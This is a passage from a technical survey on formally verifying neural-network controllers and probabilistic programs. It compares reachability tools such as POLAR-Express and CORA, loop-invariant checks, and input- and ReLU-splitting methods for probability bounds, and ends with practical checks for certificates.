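A better fit to each unit doesn't guarantee a better final bound. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compare two polynomials for the S-shaped sigmoid function, with errors of at most 0.00019 and 0.00024. After they substitute the Taylor model of the unit's input, the remainder is about ±0.047 for the more accurate polynomial and ±0.025 for the other. Because the best choice depends on later steps, as it does for the slopes of linear bounds, their tool tries both kinds and compares the results after the substitution.

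The wrapping effect can also enlarge the remainders, because every layer multiplies a box of remainders by a weight matrix. POLAR-Express instead stores the product of the weight matrices and applies it to the original box at the end, which makes the running time grow with the square of the number of layers rather than linearly.

### Evidence from neural-network controllers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared seven tools on control tasks with up to 12 state variables. Their baseline for range-only analysis connects α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, to Flow\*, an analyser for the plant. It passes only the network's output range between them. On the 29 combinations of task and network in the main table, the baseline reached no verdict on 27 and disproved the property on the other two. POLAR-Express reached a verdict on all 29. Four of the larger systems show how the other tools did (times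 in seconds):

| System | Network inputs | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | α,β-CROWN + Flow\* | JuliaReach | CORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 2.8 | proved, 1,980 | undecided, 1,806 | undecided, 30 | proved, 3.7 |
| Attitude control | 6 | proved, 8.6 | undecided, 1,272 | undecided, 583 | proved, 20 | proved, 1.9 |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | proved, 45.5 | undecided, 3,331 | undecided, 3,120 | proved, 37 | proved, 33.5 |
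| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 529 | undecided, 17,940 | undecided, 370 | undecided, 61 | unsound result |

The baseline's failures fit the pattern in the steering loop. Wide sets also slow the analysis of the plant in later steps, which helps explain why the baseline took so long even though α,β-CROWN itself is fast.

The rest of the table is harder to interpret. Verisig 2.0 also uses Taylor models that track the initial state, but it failed on three of the four systems, so keeping the dependence isn't enough if the remainders grow or the computation is too slow. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose symbols may appear in products and powers. The study classes it as a range method, yet it proved three of the four properties, but on the quadrotor its computed sets did not contain some simulated runs. The developers of POLAR-Express ran the comparison, tuned all the tools, and show the set widths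 only in plots, so the verdicts are the main numerical evidence about tightness.

JuliaReach follows a method by Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe that uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and converts between them each time the network is called. As in the Racetrack analyser, any information the conversion drops is missing from all later steps.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent comparison of such tools, an annual competition in which four tools took part on 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach, a new tool that extends α,β-CROWN, symbolically combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, so it keeps the relation between the network's input and output that the range-only baseline lost.

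CORA verified 14 of its 23 benchmark instances, found violations in seven and left two undecided. It verified cruise control in 3.2 seconds and a 12-state quadrotor in 33. On the competition's version of spacecraft docking, it stopped without a result after 95 seconds. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA computed "explodes over time". Wang, Zhou and colleagues had started the spacecraft at a fixed velocity from positions within a square 2 units wide. The competition's square is 36 units wide, the velocity also varies, and the network's layers have 256 units instead of 64. Large input regions leave more units with uncertain behaviour, as in the quantization experiments with zonotopes.

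Verification time also depends on how the controller is trained. The competition includes a robot navigation task with two networks of the same shape. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

One benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, resembles a program with branches. The network's output selects one of nine advisories, and the advisory determines which of nine networks runs next. CORA doesn't support this directly, so its developers wrote a separate algorithm for it.

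### Keeping boxes but using the relation within a step

Taylor models take a lot of computation, so some methods keep the state as a box and use the relation between the network's input and output only within each step. This is simple when the plant is linear and the network has linear bounds. If the network's output lies between two lines with slope 0.75 and the update is x - 0.5·f(x), the verifier can combine the coefficients of x before substituting the box. The result is 1 - 0.375 = 0.625, the same coefficient for x as in the zonotope.

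*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) proves that combining the coefficients gives sets at least as tight as keeping them separate. It also shows that, with small enough time steps, its method for linear plants gives the same sets as an earlier linear-bound method by Everett and colleagues. That method took 0.113 seconds on a quadrotor model with six state variables and a network with two layers of 32 units.

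For nonlinear plants, the verifier uses the fact that a state moving in continuous time can leave a box only by crossing one of its faces. To find how fast a variable's upper bound can move, it therefore needs the network's output only for states where the variable equals that bound. In a continuous version of the steering loop, this face is the single point x = 1, where the network returns exactly 1, so the bound moves inwards.

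They tested three variants on a vehicle with four state variables and a network with two layers of 100 ReLUs:

- The first variant uses the network's output range over the whole box.
- The second uses one set of linear bounds for the whole box and evaluates them on each face.
- The third runs the network verifier again for each face.

The second variant gave much smaller sets than the first in about the same time. The third gave sets close to those of the second but took much longer.

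The argument about faces doesn't apply to a program that updates its state in discrete steps, because a state in the interior can jump out of the box without touching a face. The linear combination of coefficients still applies, and *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis* extends it to nonlinear plants by bounding the plant's derivatives and combining them with the network's linear bounds. Jafarpour and colleagues report tests on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables, compared with 12 in the Taylor-model comparison. But the method still encloses the state in a box after each step, so the wrapping effect remains.

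### Unrolling several steps into one graph

If the program runs the loop a fixed number of times, the verifier can copy the loop body that many times and connect the copies into one computation graph. Back-substitution can then go from the last step to the initial draw without storing a box in between. Cai, Fan and Bak do this for systems whose controllers read camera images, unrolling several control steps into one large network that existing verifiers can analyse.

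In the rotation example, unrolling removes the wrapping effect because the eight rotation matrices multiply to the identity before the verifier evaluates any range. In the steering loop, unrolling doesn't improve the ranges in the table, but it provides the link to x₀ that tightened the probability bound. A forward zonotope analysis that keeps every symbol already gives the same benefit, but its forms grow with every step unless the verifier merges symbols.

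Running time limits how many steps a verifier can unroll. CROWN, a linear-bound method closely related to DeepPoly, takes time proportional to k²N³ for k layers of N units. Ten copies of a network have ten times as many layers, so analyzing them together takes about 100 times as long as analyzing one copy. Analyzing them separately, with a box in between, takes only ten times as long. As a compromise, the verifier can unroll a few steps at a time and store a box after each group.

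Unrolling also doesn't remove the relaxation error. Each copy of the network adds its own unstable units, and if the bounds have become wide by step ten, most of the later units will be unstable.

### Loops with no fixed number of steps

For an unbounded loop, the verifier needs a set that the loop never leaves. It can look for one with a containment check:

1. Choose a set S that contains all the initial states.
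2. Compute a sound description of the states after one step from any state in S.
3. If that description lies inside S, no run ever leaves S, because each step starts in S and therefore ends in S.

For the steering loop, let S be [-1, 1]. The zonotope gives [-0.875, 0.75] after one step, which is inside S, so the offset stays in S for any number of steps. Even linear bounds with both slopes at 0 are precise enough, because they give [-1, 1], which is S itself.

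Interval analysis cannot complete this proof. It maps a range [l, u] to [l - 0.5u, u - 0.25l], so the lower end falls whenever u is positive. Every candidate range that contains [-1, 1] has a positive u and therefore fails the check.

With several variables, the shape of S also matters. In the rotation example, no box passes, because the rotated box always extends outside the original. A regular octagon with its corners at distance 1.414 from the centre does pass, because it contains the initial square and a 45-degree turn maps it onto itself. It is also a zonotope with four noise symbols, and it gives the exact range over all steps, [-1.414, 1.414].

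Checking whether one box contains another takes two comparisons per variable, but the same check is much harder for zonotopes. CH-Zonotope, a variant for programs that iterate towards a fixed point, makes the check fast by restricting the form of the zonotopes. Checking that one shape contains the other is enough if the program later uses only the current state. If the program compares the final x with the initial draw, the verifier needs the stricter test of Goubault and Putot, which also takes the input symbols into account.

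The verifier can't unroll the loop until the range settles and use the result as S, because values at earlier steps can fall outside that range. Goubault and Putot show this with a signal filter that combines its last two outputs with its last three inputs, where each input is a new value between 0 and 1. The exact range of the output converges to about [-1.091, 2.757], but the output can reach 2.824 at step 8 and -1.121 at step 13. Goubault and Putot instead join the affine forms of successive steps, and they prove that this finds finite bounds for every stable linear filter. They report good results for some nonlinear programs but have no comparable theorem for them.

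A loop can also stop when a condition holds. Suppose the vehicle stops steering once its offset is at most 0.1 in either direction. Runs then take between 0 and 9 steps. The zonotope's range first fits inside [-0.1, 0.1] after 14 steps, which proves that every run stops by then. Using intervals, we can't prove that the loop ever stops.

No method can succeed on every unbounded loop. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that it is undecidable whether a neural-network control system can reach a given set of states. In their proof, the plant returns the network's output unchanged as the next state, so the loop is x := f(x) with three variables. One variable holds the current line number of a simple program, and the other two hold its counters. Each call to the network carries out one instruction, so the loop reaches the target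 exactly if the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. The result holds even for ReLU networks with six hidden layers and integer weights.

This also limits the probability bounds a verifier can compute. The loop in the proof starts from a single state and makes no random draws, so the probability that it ever reaches the target is either 0 or 1. A verifier that always finished with sound bounds tighter than 0 to 1 would therefore solve the halting problem. Individual programs can still be verified, as the steering loop shows. But a containment check can fail because the loop is unsafe or because the set S doesn't fit, and since the problem is undecidable, no procedure can always tell which.

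### Fresh random draws at every step

Probabilistic programs often draw new values inside the loop. For example, if wind pushes the vehicle at each step, the update becomes x := x - 0.5·f(x) + 0.1·n, with a new n drawn from [-1, 1] each time.

Adding the new draw loses no precision, because the draw is independent of x. The true range now shrinks towards [-0.4, 0.2] instead of towards 0, because the gusts keep replacing the offset that the steering removes. The slope-1 linear bounds converge to the same range. The zonotope converges to [-0.683, 0.483], which is almost twice as wide because of its relaxation errors. The containment check with [-1, 1] still works.

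The range of x is a poor guide to how likely its values are, because the vehicle gets close to an offset of 0.2 only after a long series of gusts that all push hard in the same direction, which is very unlikely. The verifier can use this fact only if it keeps the draws as separate symbols or carries a distribution of x from step to step. To carry a distribution, it can represent x as a Dempster-Shafer structure, push each of the structure's intervals through the steering update with a relational domain, and combine the results with the gust's intervals as for any independent operands. It can then merge intervals to keep their number manageable.

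This is sound for a single state variable. With several, the verifier must also keep their joint distribution. Otherwise, the dependence between them is unknown and the wrapping effect returns.

Cutting the draws into pieces quickly becomes impractical, because with four pieces per gust, 20 steps give 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. But the influence of old draws often fades. In the filter example, after 99 steps, the newest input symbol has a weight of 0.35 in the output and the oldest has a weight of about 0.000000008. Merging the oldest symbols therefore loses almost no precision, as long as the loop keeps damping them.

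The question also has to specify the time, because the probability that the vehicle is outside its lane at step 50 can be smaller than the probability that it leaves the lane at any time in the first 50 steps. If the verifier has only a separate bound for each step, it has to add them to bound the second probability, so 50 bounds of 0.01 give 0.5. That can be far too high, because a vehicle that leaves the lane may stay outside for many steps, and the sum counts every one of them. To avoid this, the program can record in a variable whether the vehicle has ever left the lane, and the verifier can bound the probability that this variable is true at the end.

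When draws are unbounded, the tails that the verifier cuts off add up over the steps. If each step makes one normal draw, cut at five standard deviations, about 0.0006 of the probability mass is undecided after 1,000 steps. In a loop that never stops, some normally distributed gust will eventually exceed any limit, so the vehicle leaves every fixed range with probability 1. No containment check can then succeed, so the verifier has to state its bound for a finite number of steps.

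The control benchmarks treat uncertainty as a range of initial states, sometimes with a small bounded disturbance, and test whether any run can fail. They provide good evidence that the relation between state and output matters in loops, but they don't show how tight the resulting probability bounds would be.

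## Splitting the input region, choosing a domain and checking the result

Most of the bounds so far came from analysing the whole range of x at once. Splitting that range into cells tightens the bounds. The verifier proves that a cell lies wholly inside the event or wholly outside it, or leaves the cell undecided. The lower bound on the probability is again the total mass of the inside cells. For the upper bound, subtracting the mass of the outside cells from 1 is safer than adding up the inside and undecided cells, because if a bug drops a cell from the list, subtraction still treats that cell as undecided.

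### Equal cells and better cells

With the interval domain and equal cells, the running example gives these bounds:

| Cells | P(d > 0.6) | P(d > 0.25) | Undecided mass for d > 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.125 to 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.1875 to 0.2813 | 0.0938 |

On a cell to the left of 0, the computed interval for d is three times as wide as the true range. For d > 0.25, the intervals of three cells next to x = -0.5 therefore always straddle the threshold. These cells stay undecided, so the undecided mass with N cells is 3/N.

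Reducing the undecided mass to 0.01 therefore takes 300 equal cells. The verifier can avoid most of that work by halving only the undecided cells. Starting from the whole range, it reduces the undecided mass to 0.006 in 51 interval evaluations, and each further halving of that mass takes only six more.

Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact on each side of x = 0, so they give the true value of 0.25 after splitting the input region once at that point. Intervals still give 0 to 1 on the same two cells.

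### How GuBPI splits a probabilistic program

GuBPI is the tool that Beutner and colleagues built to compute guaranteed bounds for programs that draw values, branch, recurse and condition on data. It works in four steps:

1. It replaces every draw with a symbol and follows both sides of every branch, recording the conditions on the symbols. Each resulting path is a program without branches.
2. If recursion goes deeper than a limit set by the user, it replaces the rest of the recursion with one interval for the result and one for the weight.
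3. On each path, it cuts the range of every draw into intervals, evaluates the path on each combination with interval arithmetic, and adds up the probabilities.
4. If the path's conditions and results are linear in the draws, it computes the volume of the region that satisfies them instead of cutting up individual draws.

The fourth step would solve the running example if each ReLU were an if-statement in the program. The program would then have four paths, only two with positive probability, and the volumes on those two would give a probability of exactly 0.25 that d > 0.25. But the number of paths can double with every unit, so this only works for tiny networks. Even without a network, GuBPI could not finish some loop-free benchmarks with many branches.

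Undecided mass loosens the bounds more when the program conditions on data. Let L₁ and U₁ bound the probability that the event and the observation both hold, and let L₂ and U₂ bound the probability that the observation holds without the event. The conditional probability of the event then lies between L₁/(L₁ + U₂) and U₁/(U₁ + L₂). Suppose the example program also observes that y is below 0.1. With 32 interval cells, the bounds on the conditional probability of d > 0.25 are 0.33 and 0.53, while the true value is 0.45. The gap between the bounds is about twice as wide as without the observation.

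Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with an earlier tool on 18 queries from the literature. GuBPI was slower on most of them, but its bounds were often much tighter. For one query about a tug-of-war program, it gave bounds of 0.6134 to 0.6135, compared with the earlier tool's 0.6126 to 0.6227. Its main weakness is that it slows down sharply as the number of random draws grows. It took 39 seconds on a mixture model with one unknown dimension and four hours on the two-dimensional version.

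*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024), a later work, deals with loops in programs whose draws are discrete.

### Why more inputs cost so much

Cutting each of n draws into k pieces gives kⁿ cells. Refining only the undecided cells helps, but these cells lie along the event's boundary, which is a surface with n - 1 dimensions. Halving the undecided mass therefore takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many cells along the boundary. That factor is 1 for one draw, 16 for five, 256 for nine and more than 500 million for 30.

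The verifier can sometimes split fewer quantities than the program has draws. If the event depends mainly on one weighted sum of the draws, a relational domain can keep that sum as a formula, and the verifier can split the sum's range. GuBPI's linear step does this for weights that depend on several draws, and Beutner and colleagues found it usually better than splitting the draws themselves.

### Branch and bound on the inputs

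Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, another version of their paper mentioned earlier, refine undecided cells with linear bounds instead of intervals. Their algorithm, PV, starts with the whole input region as one cell and probability bounds of 0 and 1. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of the undecided cells that have the most probability.
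2. Compute linear bounds on the event's margin, which in the running example is d - 0.25, over each cell.
3. Update the two probability bounds with the cells this decides, and cut the others in two.

The event may involve both the network's input and its output, so d = y - x fits without changes. The verifier must be able to compute the probability of a box directly from the distribution, as it can for independent draws with known CDFs. It can write correlated normal draws as a linear transformation of independent ones and put this transformation in front of the network as an extra layer.

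PV also has to choose which input to cut. Cutting the longest side guarantees that the cells shrink in every direction. Trying each cut with fast interval bounds and keeping the most promising one worked better in practice, but the convergence proof does not cover this rule. Alternating between the two rules keeps the guarantee and runs at a similar speed.

The proof also assumes that the event's margin has probability 0 of being exactly zero. The event d > 0 breaks this assumption because d = 0 for every x ≥ 0, which is half of all draws. ReLU networks often have such flat stretches. Raising the threshold to d > 0.001 avoids the problem. Once the input region is split into 2,000 equal cells, even the interval domain can then decide the cells to the right of 0.

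On a fairness benchmark with two or three inputs and very small networks, PV's median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for an earlier verifier, FairSquare, on the instances both solved. On a robustness study of the ACAS Xu networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, while another verifier, SpaceScanner, had a reported time of 33 minutes on more powerful hardware. Boetius and colleagues also built a harder benchmark with one to eight inputs, and PV solved seven of the eight instances within an hour.

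### Splitting on ReLU units instead

A verifier can also split on the sign of a ReLU's input. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) replaces an undecided case with two, one where the unit is on and one where it is off. The unit is linear in both, so the relaxation error it caused disappears. In the running example, splitting on both units gives the same two useful cases as cutting x at 0.

The number of cases depends on how many units are unstable rather than on how many inputs there are. This favours networks that read an image with a little noise, where there are thousands of inputs but most units stay on or stay off. Wang and Tsiotras compared two variants of their method with PV on the benchmarks of a 2025 verification competition. Each problem asked whether a property holds with probability at least 0.95 when Gaussian noise is added to an input. The table shows the share of problems settled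 within two minutes, with the better of the two variants in the last column:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Input splitting (PV) | ReLU splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linearised networks | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Control tasks | 2 to 5 | 92% | 100% |
| Text classification | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

ReLU splitting won on every benchmark with 30 or more inputs. The control tasks show that it can also win with few inputs.

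The drawback is that each case is now a region defined by many linear constraints instead of a box, and its exact probability is hard to compute in high dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated these probabilities by sampling, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. Their method is sound in theory, but the certificates in this experiment are statistical. PV adds up box probabilities and needs no sampling.

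### Cutting along the event's edge

Li and colleagues keep the cells as boxes but choose the cuts more carefully. Their method samples points in an undecided cell, keeps mainly those close to the edge between safe and unsafe outputs, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's leaves become the new cells, and a linear-bound verifier tries to prove each one safe or unsafe. The samples only determine where the cuts go, so poor samples can slow verification but can't make the bounds false.

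On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, Li and colleagues' method left 0.015 to 0.076 of the probability undecided, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStar, a verifier that follows the network's linear regions. The 0.015 came from the network on which Li and colleagues tuned their settings. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, their method took 13 to 34 seconds when run in parallel, but left 0.08 to 0.65 of the probability undecided.

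They also ran a basic branch and bound that always cuts the longest side, and it did not finish on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks within two hours. This is consistent with PV's good results on ACAS Xu, since PV chooses its cuts differently and the other studies used different distributions and questions.

Li and colleagues stopped splitting once no undecided cell had a probability above 0.00001, which limits the probability of each cell but not their total. The total was 0.076, so at least 7,600 undecided cells remained. If the certificate needs the total undecided probability to be below some limit, the verifier should test that total.

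### All the methods on the running example

The following table collects the bounds from this section and the earlier ones. The interval rows show how much the bounds depend on where the cuts are placed.

| Method | Pieces of x | P(d > 0.6) | P(d > 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Intervals | 2, cut at 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Intervals | 32 | 0 | 0.1875 to 0.2813 |
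| Exact marginals, any dependence | 1 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.125 to 0.875 |
| Exact marginals, any dependence | 2, cut at 0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.125 to 0.75 |
| Interval masses, any dependence | 4 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 |
| Interval masses with copulas, subtraction inside the network | 4 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Symbolic intervals, numbers at unstable units | 1 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.125 to 0.875 |
| Zonotope | 1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 1 |
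| Differential zonotope | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| DeepPoly, both slopes 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.167 to 0.75 |
| DeepPoly, both slopes 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Zonotope, symbolic intervals or DeepPoly | 2, cut at 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True value | | 0 | 0.25 |

The example favors the relational domains because its network changes slope at only one point. A trained network has hundreds of units that switch at different inputs, and splitting the input region once makes only a few of them stable. The results on large input regions in the zonotope section are a better guide to such networks.

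### Choosing a method

The following order tries the cheap methods first:

1. **Intervals.** Run the whole program with intervals on a few cells. If this decides the event, no relation is needed. Otherwise, use the audit to find the operation where the precision goes.
2. **Later uses of the output.** If the output feeds one expression that decides the event, put this expression into the network's graph and use back-substitution, with the slopes tuned for the event. If many later statements use the output, choose zonotopes or forward linear bounds.
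3. **Input dimension.** With up to about five draws that matter, split the inputs. With 30 or more, split on ReLU units if few are unstable. There is little evidence for the range in between, so it makes sense to try both on a small part of the problem.
4. **Products.** Cut the inputs where a factor changes sign before choosing a domain. For y·x in the running example, cutting x at 0 makes even intervals exact.
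5. **Branches.** Use the guard to narrow the inputs, then keep the two sides as separate weighted states. Join them only if there are too many, and choose the join with the event in mind.
6. **Loops.** Unroll a short loop into one graph. For a long loop, keep the state in a relational domain and merge old symbols. For an unbounded one, look for a set that passes the containment check.

If many draws matter and most units are unstable, none of these methods is likely to give tight bounds. The remaining options are to shrink the network, train it for verification, or accept a statistical guarantee and label it as such.

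Combining domains often takes less computation than finding the best one, and it works the same way as combining slope settings. Without any cuts, DeepPoly with slopes of 0 gives a lower bound of 0.167 on P(d > 0.25), and the differential zonotope gives an upper bound of 0.5. Together they leave a gap of 0.333, compared with 0.5 for the differential zonotope alone.

Another good combination is to run intervals on every cell and a relational domain only on the cells they leave undecided. With eight cells, intervals decide five and zonotopes are exact on the other three, so eight interval runs and three zonotope runs give the exact answer of 0.25.

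### Checking a finished certificate

A proof that a method is sound doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. Several quick checks can find such mistakes, but none is enough on its own.

Simulating the program can reveal errors in the certified bounds. With a million runs, the estimate of P(d > 0.25) in the running example has a standard error of about 0.0004, so an estimate more than 0.002 outside the bounds almost certainly means that something is wrong. Simulation would also expose the false lower bound of 0.0625 on P(d > 0.6) that came from assuming independence, because d never exceeds 0.6 in any run. On some of the 18 queries, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those of the earlier tool. Beutner and colleagues ran a million simulations, and the estimates fell inside GuBPI's bounds and outside the earlier tool's.

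If the program conditions on data, the sampler may be at fault, as with the pedestrian program. Simulation can also fail to expose a wrong bound on a rare event. If the certified upper bound is one in a billion and the true probability is one in ten million, a million runs will miss the event about 90% of the time. Sampling within individual cells also helps. Every draw from an inside cell must satisfy the event and every draw from an outside cell must not, so a single exception disproves the certificate, however small the cell.

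The cells must cover the input space without overlapping. Beutner and colleagues give the example of the intervals [0, 0.6] and [0.3, 1], which cover [0, 1] but count the draws between 0.3 and 0.6 twice. The intervals' probabilities add up to 1.3, so checking that the total is 1 would catch this error. A gap and an overlap with the same probability would cancel out in the total, so the check should also compare the edges of neighbouring cells.

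When the verifier splits only undecided cells, the lower bound cannot fall and the upper bound cannot rise. Bounds from runs with different settings need not be nested, but they must overlap. If the gap between the bounds stops shrinking, the program may have lost a relation that finer cells don't restore, or the event's boundary may have positive probability, as with d > 0.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds can shrink even when the verifier is unsound. If a verifier subtracts x from y as if they were independent, its bounds on P(d > 0.6) converge to 0.265 as the cells get finer, although the true value is 0.

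**Account for rounding.** Rounding enters in three places:

- The deployed program computes with rounded numbers. If this can change d by at most δ, the verifier should test d > 0.25 - δ for the upper bound and d > 0.25 + δ for the lower. In the running example, this moves each bound by only δ.
- The verifier's own arithmetic must round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.
- The sum of the cell probabilities also has an error. For a million cells added one by one, the worst case is about 0.06 in single precision, which GPUs often use, and about 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision.

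Boetius and colleagues say that a practical tool must handle rounding in the probability computations, but their paper does not cover it. A certificate computed without handling rounding is sound only for exact arithmetic.

**The verifier should be tested on known answers.** In the running example, P(d > t) = 0.5 - t for every t from 0 up to 0.5, so one small program provides any number of test cases. The tests should include common causes of false bounds, such as two calls with different inputs, a draw used twice, and a guard that depends on an earlier guard. Wang and Tsiotras first ran their method on toy networks and confirmed that its verdicts matched the true answers. Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with PSI, a tool that computes exact answers, on programs with finitely many possible results, and the two agreed every time.

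Tests on small cases can miss errors that appear only in larger ones, such as CORA's unsound result on the quadrotor. The verifier's users should therefore repeat the simulation and cell checks on the actual program for every new certificate.
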